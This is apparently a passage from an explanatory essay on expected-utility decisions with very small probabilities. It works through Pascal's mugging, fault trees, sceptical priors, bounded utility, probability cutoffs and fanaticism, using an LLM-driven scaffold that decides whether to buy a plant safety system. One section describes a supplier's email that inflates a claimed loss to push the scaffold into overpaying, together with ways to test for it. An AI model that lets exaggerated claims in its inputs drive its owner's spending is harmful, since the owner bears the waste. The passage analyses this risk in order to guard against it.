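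A very small probability is more credible when a second, independent argument supports it. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European physics laboratory, combined three arguments: that microscopic black holes would evaporate, that if they didn't they would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have shown the effects. Two runs of the same language model provide much less protection against error. If the second run shares the first's flaw half of the time, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 2,000. Measured failure rates, or an estimate from an engineer who hasn't seen the model's answer, would provide more protection than a second run.

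*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a later legal work, uses the same argument to conclude that the upper limit on the collider's risk must mostly reflect the chance that its safety assessment is flawed.

### Pascal's mugging

An expected-utility calculation with unlimited stakes can be exploited. In Bostrom's short dialogue *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), named after a phrase of Eliezer Yudkowsky's, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to repay him with an enormous reward. Pascal thinks this is almost certainly a lie, but he gives the promise a tiny probability of being true. Because his utility has no upper limit, the mugger can always name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

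A scaffold that reads losses from its input could face the same problem. Suppose a supplier claims in an email that its valve will prevent a $1 billion explosion, and the model gives that claim a probability of 1 in 10,000. The scaffold will then pay up to $100,000 for the valve. If the supplier changes the billion to a trillion and the model only halves the probability, the scaffold will pay up to $50 million. To remove the incentive to exaggerate, the stated probability has to fall by at least the same factor as the claimed loss rises.

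A developer can test for this by raising the claimed loss in steps and recording the model's stated probability at each step. A simple protection is to have the code take losses only from a list the owner has approved, but the scaffold would then ignore a truthful warning about a danger that isn't on the list.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends taking warnings of disaster seriously even when the probability is low. It considers the objection, based on Pascal's mugging, that if a large enough claimed disaster justifies action at any probability, the principle could prohibit almost anything. The paper replies that this isn't relevant to the risks of AI because the claimed probabilities there are far from tiny. This is a good reply if those probabilities are roughly right. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey weakens it, at least for figures from the public, because the same people gave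 2% for one version of the question and 1 in 30 million for another.

### Building the probability from parts

Engineers often estimate the probability of a rare accident with a fault tree, a diagram that breaks the accident down into combinations of more common failures. Suppose a plant explodes only if the pump fails, the shutdown valve sticks and the alarm is silent, each with a probability of 1 in 100 given the ones before. The probability of an explosion is then the product, one in a million. Engineers can't measure that directly, but with a thousand tests of the valve they could estimate its failure rate to within about 0.3 percentage points. A language model can help by listing the routes to an accident, while the probabilities come from records. Parulekar and Liu estimate the probabilities of rare model outputs similarly, as a product of larger conditional probabilities.

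The calculated risk can be far too low if the tree leaves out a route to failure. Suppose there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a power failure that stops the pump, the valve and the alarm together. The true risk is then slightly above 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times the calculated product, even though every measured rate may be correct. A tree can't include a route that nobody thought of, so the floor described by Ord and colleagues still applies.

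### Limiting the influence of extreme estimates

Holden Karnofsky, in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), recommends combining an estimate with a sceptical prior, a distribution of how large such effects usually are. Smith and Winkler use the same calculation to correct for the optimizer's curse. Suppose effects of this type have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error in a claimed effect x has a standard deviation of x. The adjusted estimate is then x/(1 + x²). A claim of 1 becomes 0.5, and a claim of 1,000 becomes 0.001, so exaggerating a claim beyond 1 lowers the adjusted estimate.

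This result depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 makes a true effect of 1,000 practically impossible. But losses from wars, epidemics and industrial accidents include a few that are far larger than the rest, and a prior that allows for such cases shrinks extreme estimates much less. A normal prior protects the owner from the mugger, but it also leads the owner to dismiss honest warnings of a catastrophe.

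Correcting the probability instead of the loss also needs care, because the formula, applied on a logarithmic scale, gives the median of the corrected distribution, while an expected-utility calculation uses the mean. Suppose risks like this one are typically 1 in 10 million, with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the errors in the model's stated risks have a standard deviation of three powers of ten. For a stated risk of 1 in 10,000, the corrected median is 1 in 5 million, which is below the threshold. The mean is about 2 in a million because the distribution includes some much higher risks. That is above the threshold, so the scaffold should buy the system.

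Another remedy is to limit utility, so that no outcome counts as worse than a fixed loss. If the owner treats all losses above 10 million as equally bad, the threshold rises from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, and the supplier gains nothing by writing "trillion" instead of "billion". For a company that would be bankrupt at 10 million, the limit may accurately describe its interests, but it doesn't describe those of the people living near the plant. A limit on losses of life would also imply that, once enough people are at risk, putting a million more at risk makes no difference.

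Ignoring very small probabilities is simpler. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested treating any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. At that cutoff, an owner facing a 1 in 20,000 risk of explosion would save 1,000 and accept an expected loss of 50,000. Bradley Monton defends the approach in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) but lets each person choose a cutoff. His own is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is too low to affect the plant decision.

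Any probability cutoff makes the choice depend on how the scaffold divides up the possibilities. If an explosion can happen in 1,000 separate ways, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million, the total risk is 1 in 10,000. Code that drops every probability below 1 in a million would drop all 1,000 and calculate a total risk of zero. DeLLMa's farming example has about 43 million states, with an average probability of 1 in 43 million, so the same code would drop nearly all of them.

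Petra Kosonen argues in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) that people who ignore small probabilities can also be exploited through a series of trades, because their preferences reverse. Suppose the cutoff is one in a million, and a coin toss decides whether the plant will face a 1.5-in-a-million risk of explosion (heads) or none (tails). Before the toss, the overall risk is 0.75 in a million, so the owner ignores it and would sell the right to buy the safety system for almost nothing. If the coin lands on heads, the risk is above the cutoff, the expected loss is 1,500, and the owner would pay to get that right back. The owner could have foreseen this reversal before selling.

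### Ranges of probability

A scaffold can also work with a range instead of a single number. Suppose the runs and the owner's doubts support any risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. A well-known rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized in 1989, is to choose the action with the highest worst-case expected utility over the range. Buying the system costs 1,000 at any risk, while going without has an expected loss of up to 100,000, so the owner should buy under this rule. Minimizing the largest possible regret gives the same answer, since that regret is 900 for buying and 99,000 for going without.

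For this decision, both rules depend only on the top of the range. Someone who can raise it can therefore trigger the purchase, as the mugger could by naming a larger reward. With 10,000 hazards and the same range for each, either rule leads to buying every system. A more permissive rule allows any action that is best for at least one probability in the range. Here it allows both buying and not buying. That accurately reflects what the estimates support, but it doesn't give the scaffold an answer, so a person would have to decide.

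### Following the sum

Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that the alternatives to following the expected-utility calculation are worse. Fanaticism here means that a gamble with any chance of success above zero is better than any certain benefit, if the finite benefit it offers is large enough. One of his arguments uses a chain of small trades that starts with a certain benefit of 1. A 90% chance of a benefit of 100, or of something far larger, seems better, and an 81% chance of a still larger benefit seems better again. If every step is an improvement, and "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last gamble is better than the certain benefit, even when its chance of success is about one in a million, as it is after 131 steps.

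Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to identify a step at which no increase in the benefit could make up for reducing the chance of success by a tenth. That is hard to defend for any particular step, which counts against both a cutoff and a limit on utility.

Wilkinson's argument takes the probabilities as given. It supports buying the safety system if the risk of an explosion is 1 in 10,000 and not buying it if the risk is 1 in 10 million. If a model states 1 in 10,000 for a plant whose true risk is 1 in 10 million, the owner can follow the argument correctly and still waste 900.
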